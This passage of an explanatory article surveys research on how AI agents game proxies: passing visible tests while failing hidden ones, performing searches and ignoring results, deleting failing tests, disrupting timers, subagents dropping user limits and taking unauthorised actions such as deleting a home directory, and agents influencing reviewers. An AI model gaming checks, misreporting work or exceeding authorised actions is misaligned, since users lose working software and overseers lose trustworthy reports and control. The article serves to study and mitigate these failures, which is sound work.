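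Such deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. In one database, the code for grouping rows could not find columns from a joined table, because the features shared no record of the columns. This database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues say the agent was not deliberately cheating here. Its score rewarded each feature separately, and work on the connections between them would not have raised it.

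### Was it gaming or lack of ability?

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, but some of it could have a simpler explanation. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so an honest programmer of limited skill would also do worse on the hidden tests. Weaker models did have larger gaps, which could mean that they lacked the ability to build a coherent system or that they took shortcuts because doing the task honestly was too hard for them.

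One experiment in the paper helps separate these explanations. The researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set without changing the hidden tests. The database gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could have connected the features but had no reason to. The gap rose by 25 points for the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. In those cases the agents probably found the combinations too difficult. The database result is less certain than it looks because that task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth nine points.

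Further experiments could help explain why programs pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones. Researchers could write new hidden tests of single features, no harder than the visible tests. A program that fails these has been fitted to the visible tests, whereas one that passes them and fails only the tests that combine features has a problem with how its parts connect. Researchers could also give skilled programmers the same specification and visible tests, to measure how much of the gap between visible and hidden scores comes from difficulty alone. They could also ask a model to repair the failed combinations, since an easy repair would mean it already had the ability to get them right.

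A case study in *SpecBench* shows another cause of a gap between visible and hidden test scores. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler of 186,000 lines under human supervision, using a well-known collection of more than 900 test programs. The compiler had not been optimised for *SpecBench*, where it scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones. It passed over 97% of the tests that combined features in valid programs. Nearly all its failures came from accepting programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that gives a function three inputs when it takes two. The collection used to develop it contained only valid programs, so nobody had checked whether it rejected invalid ones. The hidden tests for this task therefore measure this as well as whether features work together, and a gap doesn't by itself show that an agent gamed the tests.

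Users of the software face the same failures whether the agent couldn't do the work or had no incentive to, but the remedy depends on the cause. Better tests help only when the incentive was missing, and they may give an agent that can't do the work more checks to get around.

### Errors in the plan itself

An agent can also understand the overall objective but break it into steps that are wrong, incomplete, badly ordered or wasteful. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this a sub-plan error. For example, moving a database might involve copying the data and then deleting the old backup. An agent that deletes the backup first has nothing to fall back on if the copying fails.

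In one of the recorded failures, a user asked for several statistics about high schools in a California county, including enrolment, exam results and the largest school. The agent wrote a single query that counted the schools with high poverty. In another, an agent controlling a robot arm picked up one cube and then tried to pick up a second without putting down the first, although each movement was reasonable on its own.

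Wang, Bai and colleagues collected 3,132 runs by two older models, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, and used another model to classify the 1,995 failures. Planning errors, which include badly chosen single actions as well as sub-plan errors, were the most common type for both models. They made up 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude's. By type of work, the share was:

- 94.9% for robot tasks
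- 79.3% for databases
- 74.9% for websites
- 36.7% for operating-system commands

The two highest figures rest on only 78 and 53 failed runs. The model's classifications agreed well with a human expert's, but the sample was only 40 runs, and two human experts agreed with each other less well. The paper argues that planning errors become more important as tasks get longer. But its detailed figures break failures down by type of work and by model, so they are better evidence that planning errors are common than that longer tasks cause them.

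Many of these errors are plain mistakes unrelated to Goodhart's law. They become harder to catch when each step has its own check, because a step can pass its check even though it should have come later or not at all. In the example above, the check "backup deleted" passes. Wang, Bai and colleagues recommend that agents verify and repair their plans as they go, which would catch some of these errors, but they did not test this.

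### Tool calls for show

An obvious check for a subgoal such as "look up the evidence" is whether the agent ran a search. An agent can pass this check by searching and then ignoring the results. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this *tool-call hacking*. They found it in research agents whose training rewarded well-formed tool calls and correct final answers. An agent can earn both rewards without using the search results if it runs a search and then answers from memory.

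The final answer may even be right, which makes the problem hard to see. Ma and colleagues describe two signs of it. During training, an agent may come to use the same one or two tools for every question. Its reasoning and answer may also stay the same when someone changes the content of the search results in a way that ought to matter. The second sign is stronger evidence, because changing the results directly tests whether the answer depends on them.

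As a remedy, Ma and colleagues label every search result. At each step, the agent must state whether the last results were useful and, if so, cite the labels of the ones it relied on. A citation is only a proxy for use, since an agent could cite a page it had ignored. So the training also alters the cited evidence and rewards the agent if its judgement of how useful the evidence is changes accordingly. They studied only tools that retrieve information, arguing that the result of running code is easier to observe, so its use is harder to fake.

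### Handing subgoals to other agents

An agent with a large task may give some of the subgoals to other agents, often called *subagents*. This keeps each agent's working memory free for its own part, but a subagent may never see what the user wrote. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, a subagent's only context is a written brief from the main agent. The main agent then sees only the subagent's report, so each agent misses whatever the other leaves out. *SemaClaw* (2026) makes a similar point about personal assistants, where using subagents is flexible but relies on the main agent's wording instead of a fixed format that software could check.

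When a task is split up, its limits seem to get lost more easily than its goals. *MasDrift* tested agents on 600 office tasks that each combine work the user wants done with actions that need the user's approval. For example, an agent may be asked to prepare a batch of payments but not issue them. A single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks on average. When a supervising agent divided the work among others, the rate was 11.7%, although the groups also completed more tasks. The rate of reserved actions rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. The deeper groups also had more agents and made more handoffs, so the number of levels may not fully explain the increase.

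More than 70% of the losses happened at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task. Further levels mostly added agents that could act on a request that no longer included the limit. Groups of agents with no supervisor took reserved actions in only 0.7% of tasks, probably because the agent that received the user's request could act on it directly.

Mixing models raised the rate of reserved actions. When GPT-5.6 Sol led a group of its own copies under a supervisor, the group took reserved actions in 1.0% of tasks. For groups of only the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate was about 9%. When Sol led Nano workers, a natural way to save money, it was 24.9%. Sol often dropped or weakened the limit when it passed on the work, but copies of Sol tended to avoid reserved actions anyway, while Nano did not. Testing each model only with its own copies would therefore have underestimated the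 rate for the mixed group.

*MasDrift* compares this to a July 2026 incident in which a user asked a Codex agent running Sol to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorised.

A limit can lose its force even if the handoff still mentions it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that needs a security review before anyone sends it outside the company. One agent correctly notes that the approval is missing, but the handoff describes it as a formality to complete afterwards, and the next agent sends the document. The researchers had agents act on 64 weakened handoffs, with and without a full description of the limit. Restoring the description cut the rate of forbidden actions from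 85.2% to zero.

Sun and colleagues deliberately produced handoffs under conditions likely to weaken the limits, and told the receiving agents to treat the handoffs as authoritative, so these figures don't show how often handoffs go wrong in ordinary use. The experiment does show that the receiving agents would have respected the limit if they had known it was binding. It also shows that checking only the final action can miss a defective handoff. A simple instruction to look for authorisation reduced forbidden actions to 1.6%, but the handoffs were as defective as before, and another agent might have acted on them.

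Agents that can talk to each other still have trouble fitting their work together. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of agents to add one feature each to the same program. The features were compatible but usually affected overlapping code. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. Messages between the agents reduced direct code conflicts but did not raise the success rate. Two pieces of code can merge without conflict and still fail when they run together. Khatua and colleagues chose features likely to interfere, and newer models may cooperate better.

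Larger teams of agents leave similar gaps. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) examined software that groups of agents wrote from scratch. Most failed items worked in part. In one case, deleting an account logged the user out but left the user's messages in place. The agents could write the code well enough but struggled mainly to make the parts complete and consistent with one another.

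### Testing the whole, and the connections

The most direct remedy is to test the finished work as the user would use it. For the inbox, someone could choose 20 messages the user is likely to need, such as the electricity bill and the latest project update, and check whether each is easy to find after the run. This would catch the missing project updates, whichever subgoal caused the problem. The agent shouldn't know which messages are on the list, or it could file those 20 correctly and neglect the rest.

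For the same reason, the agent that does the work shouldn't write the only tests of it. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) found that agents handling a whole software repair wrote worse tests than agents handling one phase of it. The first group's tests were often trivial ones that their own code was sure to pass. Asking an agent to review its own work for gaming is not a reliable substitute for independent tests. In the earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, such reviews reduced gaming on graphics-chip programs from 78.5% of cases to about 60% under some settings. But one of those settings increased gaming from 44.1% to 64.8% on a different set of programming problems.

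Whole-task tests take a lot of work to build. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that they need a realistic environment, realistic requests, and a way to detect side effects such as changed files or calls to outside services. The same agent may also behave differently each time, so one successful run is weak evidence. In *SpecBench*, the average task needed 59 visible tests, 93 hidden ones, and a reference solution to show that the tests were fair.

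A test of the whole task can also miss rare failures. If the agent has misfiled 1% of the important messages, a random sample of 20 important messages has an 18% chance of including a misfiled one. When a test does fail, the cause may be unclear. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, notes that an end-to-end score shows that something is broken but not which component to fix. If the agent sees the hidden test results after every attempt to help it find the fault, those results become another target. One compromise is to use some whole-task tests for diagnosis during the work and save others for the end.

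Testing the connections between stages makes faults easier to locate. The simplest way is to repeat all the earlier checks after each new stage, which would catch many of the errors that agents in *FeatureArc* overlooked. Ten stages with one check each then take 55 checks instead of 10. Repeating the checks finds features that have stopped working, but not faults in combinations that nobody has tested.

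A more systematic method is to write a *contract* for each part, stating what it requires from the other parts and what it guarantees in return. With 30 parts, one could then verify 30 contracts instead of testing 435 pairs, provided the contracts cover every way the parts affect each other. *ConVer* (2026) uses language models to help prove that C programs satisfy such contracts. It succeeded on 82–96% of a set of fairly simple programs and 46–62% of a harder set. Even a complete proof shows only that the program meets its contracts and stated requirements, which may not be what the user meant.

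When agents delegate work, the equivalent is to compare each action with the user's original request instead of the latest handoff. *MasDrift* tested this with a separate agent that read the request and listed which tools the group could use, for what purpose, and which needed further approval. Software then checked each pending tool call against these rules. This reduced unauthorised actions in every combination of models tested. It also lowered the share of tasks completed by 1.6 percentage points overall and added processing equal to 7–19% of what the working agents used. Passing the rules down from agent to agent worked much worse. The agents made them stricter at each handoff, and in the worst case the system blocked more than half of the tool calls the task required.

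## Why repeated attempts widen the gap

An agent rarely gets a hard task right the first time. It makes an attempt, runs a check, reads the result and tries again, then hands over whichever attempt scored best. Nobody retrains the model during the run, but the retries still optimise for the proxy, because the score determines which attempt the user receives. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the *winner's curse* in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the bidder with the highest estimate wins, but has usually overestimated and pays too much.

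### Keeping the best of many attempts

A winning score is partly luck, an effect Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, and the luck grows with the number of attempts. Take again the agent that tries several inbox rules and keeps the best-scoring one. Let V be a rule's true value and X the error in its score, so the score is U = V + X. Assume V and X are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

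The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, so the best of n attempts has an expected score of √2 × eₙ, where eₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. V and X contribute equally to this score, so the expected true value is half of it.

| Attempts | Expected score of the winner | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

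Going from 10 attempts to 1,000 roughly doubles both the true value and the overstatement, each rising from 1.09 to 2.29. The user gets a better rule, but anyone who trusts the score overestimates its value by more. The returns also diminish, since the first 10 attempts add 1.09 to the true value and the next 990 add only 1.20.

A noisier check makes the gap much wider. The real share of the winner's lead is σ²ᵥ / (σ²ᵥ + σ²ₓ), where σᵥ and σₓ are the standard deviations of the true value and the error. If σₓ is three times σᵥ, only a tenth of the lead is real. The best of 1,000 attempts would score about 10.3 but have a true value of about 1.0.

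Many checks return only a pass or a fail, and the agent stops at the first pass. Suppose each attempt at a difficult bug has a 1% chance of fixing it and a 1% chance of passing the tests without fixing it. With one attempt, the agent nearly always fails, and the user knows it. With up to 100 attempts, it gets a pass 87% of the time, and half of those passes are false. If the agent can't fix the bug at all, it still gets a pass 63% of the time. Retrying therefore replaces failures the user would have noticed with false passes.

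Real attempts are not independent. An agent may repeat the same mistake, so 100 attempts can amount to far fewer independent ones. It also reads the error messages and can aim the next attempt at whatever the check rewards, which is stronger pressure than retrying at random. Rejected attempts can also have lasting effects, which the calculation ignores. If the third of ten attempts emailed a client, the client still has that email even if the seventh attempt is chosen.

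In this model more attempts always help, at least a little, but with language models they can reduce accuracy. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a small Llama model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a *reward model*, a model trained to score answers, picked one. On grade-school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Independent, normally distributed errors can't produce a decline like this, so at least one of those assumptions must have failed.

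### When errors can be enormous

When errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are so rare that they hardly matter. Now suppose an agent is trying to speed up a program. The timer measures 99 in 100 attempts exactly, so their scores equal their true values, which again follow a standard normal distribution. The remaining attempt happens to disrupt the timer, which then falsely reports a speed-up of anywhere from a hundredfold to a millionfold. Such an attempt outscores every correctly timed one, but its true value is on average no higher than that of a first try.

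The expected true value of the winner is then 0.99ⁿ × eₙ, where 0.99ⁿ is the chance that no attempt has confused the timer and eₙ is the expected value of the best honest attempt. This product is 1.39 for 10 attempts, peaks at about 1.53 for a little over 20, falls to 0.92 for 100 and is practically zero for 1,000.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose that V and X are independent, V has a finite mean, X has a slightly stronger form of heavy tail, and V's own tail is sufficiently lighter. Then

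E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

If the error X is heavy-tailed and the agent accepts only attempts that score at least t, then for high enough t the accepted work is on average no better than work chosen without looking at the score. This is because a very high score usually comes from an extreme error. If X instead has a very light tail and is independent of the true value V, and V has no upper limit, the expected true value of the accepted work grows without limit as t rises.

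Whether the error is independent of the true value matters as much as how heavy its tail is. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value V is standard normal, and the error X has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of quality. But the highest scores go to mediocre work, because only mediocre work has errors, and the expected true value falls back to zero as the score threshold rises.

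The true value can fall below average only if the error is related to it, so that whatever inflates the score also damages the work. An agent that deletes a failing test, for example, raises its score and makes the work worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that language-model reward models have this kind of error. They scored tens of thousands of texts with two such models and also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The results were consistent with light tails, so heavy tails probably don't explain the declines that other researchers have seen, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

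The check used to score an agent may have worse errors than a reward model. A test pass rate can't exceed 100%, so it can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, but running speed, profit and tickets closed have no upper limit. The agent may also be able to change the measurement itself. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking lists rewritten tests and exploits of logs and programming interfaces among the failures of agents with tools. Capping the score removes the heavy tail, but it can create a new error. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

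### Can a proxy be safe to push?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a better proxy score can never mean a worse result. They compare *policies*, rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π by the true standard, and J₂(π) by the proxy. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ with

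J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

and *unhackable* otherwise.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot cleans each room either always or never, because it then never ranks a worse choice above a better one.

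That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The attic-only policy scores higher on the proxy (1 against 0.9), although its true value is lower (1 against 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the agent can choose from all possible policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for all policies. The same is true if the agent is limited to policies that are close to the best by the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic. If the set of policies is finite and they don't all behave alike, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, but the theorem doesn't give an easy way to find it.

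The proof assumes finitely many situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. A user may also care about history, such as whether the agent asked before deleting something. The theorem can still cover a run of limited length if the whole record so far is treated as the current situation. Language models choose actions probabilistically, so the impossibility result is the relevant one for agents. A short list of permitted procedures is closer to the finite case, provided the agent can't alter or mix them.

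But a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. The definition counts any misranked pair, even if the agent would never find it. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, but its proxy would count as hackable just because the robot could do so while neglecting the dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict test, under which hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under a base policy, such as typical human driving for a self-driving car. The inbox example with normal errors shows the difference. Some rules score higher than better ones, so the proxy is hackable, but choosing by score always leaves the user better off on average than taking the first attempt.

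### When more optimisation starts to hurt

Optimizing a proxy can help at first and then do harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), whose model of omitted features Neth builds on, illustrates this with a system that ranks posts. Its owner cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The true value is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and quality of engagement.

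Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. Shifting effort towards the proxy raises the total at first, to a maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being are at zero, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the total drops to 14.1, below where it began.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large. Let U(s) be the user's true value in state s, and let a state be possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Both functions are continuous and increase with every attribute. The main condition is that, for every level u, the possible states with U(s) ≥ u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. A suitable form of diminishing returns on every attribute is enough to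 ensure this. Then, for any level u, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute leaves the user's value at or below u if that attribute can fall low enough.

The theorem's assumption that the proxy omits something nearly always holds for agents. Its assumption that attributes compete for resources holds only sometimes. Making a program faster may well make it harder to read, but an agent can file newsletters without losing family photographs. The theorem also assumes that the agent optimizes the proxy to its limit, but many runs end once a check passes or the budget runs out. It therefore applies better to open-ended instructions, such as "keep cutting our cloud costs", than to instructions with a clear end point, such as "get these tests to pass".

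*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the turning point geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The achievable points fill a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction, and a policy earns more the further its point lies in that direction. The difference between the true reward and the proxy is the angle θ between their directions.

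Someone who wants to go north but is told to go north-east makes progress until they reach a wall that runs east-south-east. Following the wall still takes them somewhat further north-east, but it also takes them south. Similarly, if θ is less than 90°, optimising the proxy raises the true reward until the policy reaches a face of the solid. The policy then has to move along that face, which may lower the true reward, and it changes direction again at each new face.

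Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses, with randomly chosen rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Falls were less common when the angle was small, and milder for agents that gave little weight to distant rewards. The percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often the true reward starts to fall for language-model agents.

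### Stopping early

The simplest limit on optimisation pressure is to stop sooner. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to do so, given an upper bound on θ. The agent stops when a further step would raise the proxy, per unit of change in behaviour, by less than

‖R‖ × sin θ,

where ‖R‖ is the rate at which the proxy rises when nothing is in the way. If the angle could be as large as 30°, the agent should stop once the rate has fallen to half of this. Up to that point, no true reward within 30° of the proxy can have started to fall.

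The rule prevented every decline in the experiments. But it stops as soon as any plausible true reward would fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising, which lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the bound on θ is too small, the guarantee fails. For a language-model agent, nobody can list every situation or measure θ exactly, though experts could estimate it by reviewing some results. The calculation still suggests a practical warning sign, when large changes in an agent's approach start to bring only small gains in its score.

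Stopping early here means capping n, the number of attempts. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on how selection shifts the scores, expected true value has at most one turning point as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A single turning point makes the best cap easier to find. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows cases where more attempts always help.

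Finding the right cap on attempts requires some true scores. Khalaf and colleagues tested their method on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, using a larger reward model's scores as the truth. Where selection by a weaker model eventually lowered the true score, they could find the number of attempts at which it peaked. For an agent, an expert could grade the attempt selected from 1, 5, 20 and 100 tries on a sample of tasks. The right cap may not carry over to other work. In the timer example it is a little over 20, but it would be above 100 if only one attempt in a thousand confused the timer.

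Agents that revise a single piece of work also have to choose when to stop, because the worst gaps in SpecBench often grew as the agents kept working.

### Choosing at random among good options

*Quantilisation* limits optimisation pressure without limiting the number of attempts. The agent ranks options from a base distribution of ordinary behaviour by score, then picks at random from the top fraction q, for example the best 10%. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed the method in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises.

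A quantiliser can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If one ordinary attempt in 10,000 would wipe the user's disk, a 10% quantiliser does so at most once in 1,000. The total expected harm from such hidden failures is likewise at most ten times the base level. Keeping the best of 1,000 attempts can make an action up to 1,000 times as likely, because a top-scoring action needs to come up only once to be chosen. The table applies both methods to the inbox example with normal errors and to the timer example.

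| Choice | True value, normal errors | True value, timer example |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| Best of 20 | 1.32 | 1.53 |
| Best of 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| Random choice from the top 100 of 1,000 | 1.24 | 1.62 |

Quantilisation gives up nearly half the benefit of 1,000 attempts when the errors are harmless. It keeps most of the benefit when some errors are enormous, although one result in ten will still come from a malfunctioning timer.

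How well quantilisation works depends on how rare the bad behaviour is to begin with. If the agent games the timer in one ordinary attempt in ten, the top 10% may consist entirely of those attempts. Reinforcement learning can raise that rate before the run starts, by making behaviour that scored well more common. Sampling from the agent's own behaviour is therefore riskier than sampling from examples of careful human work.

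An agent that picks from the top 10% of actions at each step can make a particular sequence of five actions up to 10⁵ times as likely, so a harmful sequence that normally occurs once in a million runs could occur in one run in ten. The limit therefore has to apply to whole plans rather than to each step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to decisions with many steps and shows that finding such a policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. That result applies to problems with a finite list of situations, which are much simpler than an agent's work on a real computer.

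*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out when the guarantee holds. Let k be the largest average harm from the base behaviour that the proxy doesn't measure. If actions can be worse than their scores but never better, a quantiliser's expected true value is at least its expected score minus k/q. If actions can be better or worse than their scores by any amount, only copying the base behaviour has a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* argues that fully general autonomous tasks fall into the second case, because an action can have complicated effects long afterwards.

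Tests so far are modest. Carey used three simulated tasks. In one, the proxy was how far a hopping robot leaned forward, and an agent trained on it fell over. Quantilisers achieved more true reward than the proxy-trained agents in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation of human play only in the robot task. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a test in a grid where one tile showed the highest reward but was worth nothing. An ordinary learning agent spent almost all its time on that tile. A quantiliser earned much more true reward, but its results varied more.

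The closest recent test on language models penalises unusual answers. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the Llama model's typical answers. The network predicts badly on unfamiliar answers, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from each answer's score. With 512 answers to choose from, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on the maths problems and from 1.7% to 11.0% on BIG-Bench Hard. But choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model gave 22.1% on BIG-Bench Hard, so using the reward model's score lowered accuracy on those problems. The network was trained only on maths problems, so the penalty's gain on BIG-Bench Hard suggests that the method can carry over to other kinds of question. Yu and colleagues chose among single answers, so their results don't show whether a similar penalty would work on whole runs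 with tools, where a good solution to a new problem may also look unusual.

Limiting an agent's average departure from normal behaviour constrains it less than limiting each action. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, an agent can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while its behaviour stays almost identical to normal by the standard measure, KL divergence. It only has to make extreme scores slightly more frequent. For example, an agent that behaves normally in 999 runs and reports an absurd result in the thousandth could pass a review of its average conduct.

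### Revising the proxy during the work

Early stopping and quantilisation leave the proxy unchanged. The user could instead correct it as its omissions start to matter. In the ranking example, revenue and engagement are good targets at the start, when both are low. Once all four attributes are equal, the owner should stop the system or tell it to protect diversity and well-being.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly revising the proxy can guarantee improvement. At each review, the proxy should contain the attributes that currently bring the user the most value per unit of resource. The agent must be efficient, meaning that it never sacrifices an omitted attribute without gaining something for the proxy. Without that assumption, it could do serious damage for a negligible gain, and the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. The agent also mustn't change the world too much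 between reviews. That is hard to ensure when an agent can make hundreds of tool calls before the user checks on it, unless the harness pauses it after a certain amount of change instead of a certain amount of time.

The user can also forbid the agent to change anything the proxy doesn't mention. In the model, every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, and the user can reach the best possible outcome by also revising the proxy regularly and comparing the most and least valuable attributes at each review. In practice, nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone, but a harness can enforce part of the rule, for example by giving the agent write access to only one folder.

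*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes a related approach, using feedback to correct a faulty proxy. One of its theorems rules out hacking of the repaired proxy in the sense used in *Correlated Proxies*, so the policy that scores highest on that proxy is at least as good for the user as the reference policy. That policy could still be much worse than the best available one.

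Revision takes the user's attention, and it works only if the user can see what has gone wrong. Someone who checks only the number of messages in an inbox will not discover that the project updates are missing. The agent must also leave the user free to change its instructions, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explicitly assume. An agent that can delay a review or influence what the reviewer sees can keep raising its score on a proxy that the user would have replaced.

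## How small errors add up over many steps

An agent with a good target and a sound check can still fail by making mistakes along the way. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a run of 100 steps has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no errors.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how long a task can be for an agent to still succeed with probability s. If the agent gets each step right with probability p and a single error ruins the task, the maximum length is ln s / ln p steps.

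| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps | 1 step |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 105 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 1,054 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lets an agent complete tasks about ten times as long, even though the gain on a test of single steps is only 0.9 percentage points.

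Repairing errors works as well as avoiding them. If a reviewer fixes nine errors in ten, the rate of lasting errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. This assumes that the reviewer adds no errors of its own. If it also spoils one correct step in a thousand, success is only about 82%.

### The half-life of an agent

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured task length by the time a person would need. METR's results at the time fitted a *constant hazard* reasonably well, which means that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however far it has got. Its chance of success then halves with each fixed increase in task length, and that increase, the agent's half-life, is its 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance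 of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

A constant hazard implies that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports a larger gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The paper fitted a Weibull curve, in which the chance of completing a task of length t is exp(−(t/a)ᵏ). Here a sets the scale and k determines how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

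The choice of curve matters most to someone who needs high reliability. The table shows what each curve would imply for an agent with a 50% horizon of twelve hours, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6.

| Success rate needed | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

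On tasks longer than twelve hours, the order reverses. On a 24-hour task, the agent would succeed 25% of the time with a constant hazard and 35% with k = 0.6.

The bottom row is unreliable. Ord notes that the curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. There are too few failures on very short tasks to tell which curve is right.

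### Does an agent get more reliable as it goes on?

A hazard that falls over time across many tasks doesn't show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works on any one of them. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per minute, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agent would complete 63% of ten-minute tasks. If every task had the same hazard, it would then complete only 6% of one-hour tasks. With this mix it would complete 27%, nearly all of them easy ones.

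Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that in a model where tasks differ in difficulty, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 is equally consistent with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. More data of the same kind would not show which of the three is correct.

Running each task twice helps show whether the hazard changes within a task. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task, so both short runs should succeed as often as the one long run. More generally, if S(t) is the success rate at length t, two runs at length t both succeed with probability S(2^(1/k) × t), where k now describes the hazard within a task. Zhao applied this test to METR's repeated runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For several of the strongest models, the results suggested a rising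 hazard.

This method assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a task that lasts only an hour. Zhao tested a similar assumption with a chain of sums, in which each answer feeds into the next. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, got the first 24 sums right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the same sums began a task of 48. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that models read). A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop when the task grew from 48 sums to 96.

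So a longer task can make even its early steps harder, and METR's results can't show whether this happens in software work. The experiment tested small models on arithmetic, not agents using tools, but it is a good reason not to assume that an agent has become safer to leave alone because it made no errors in the first hour.

### How one mistake leads to another

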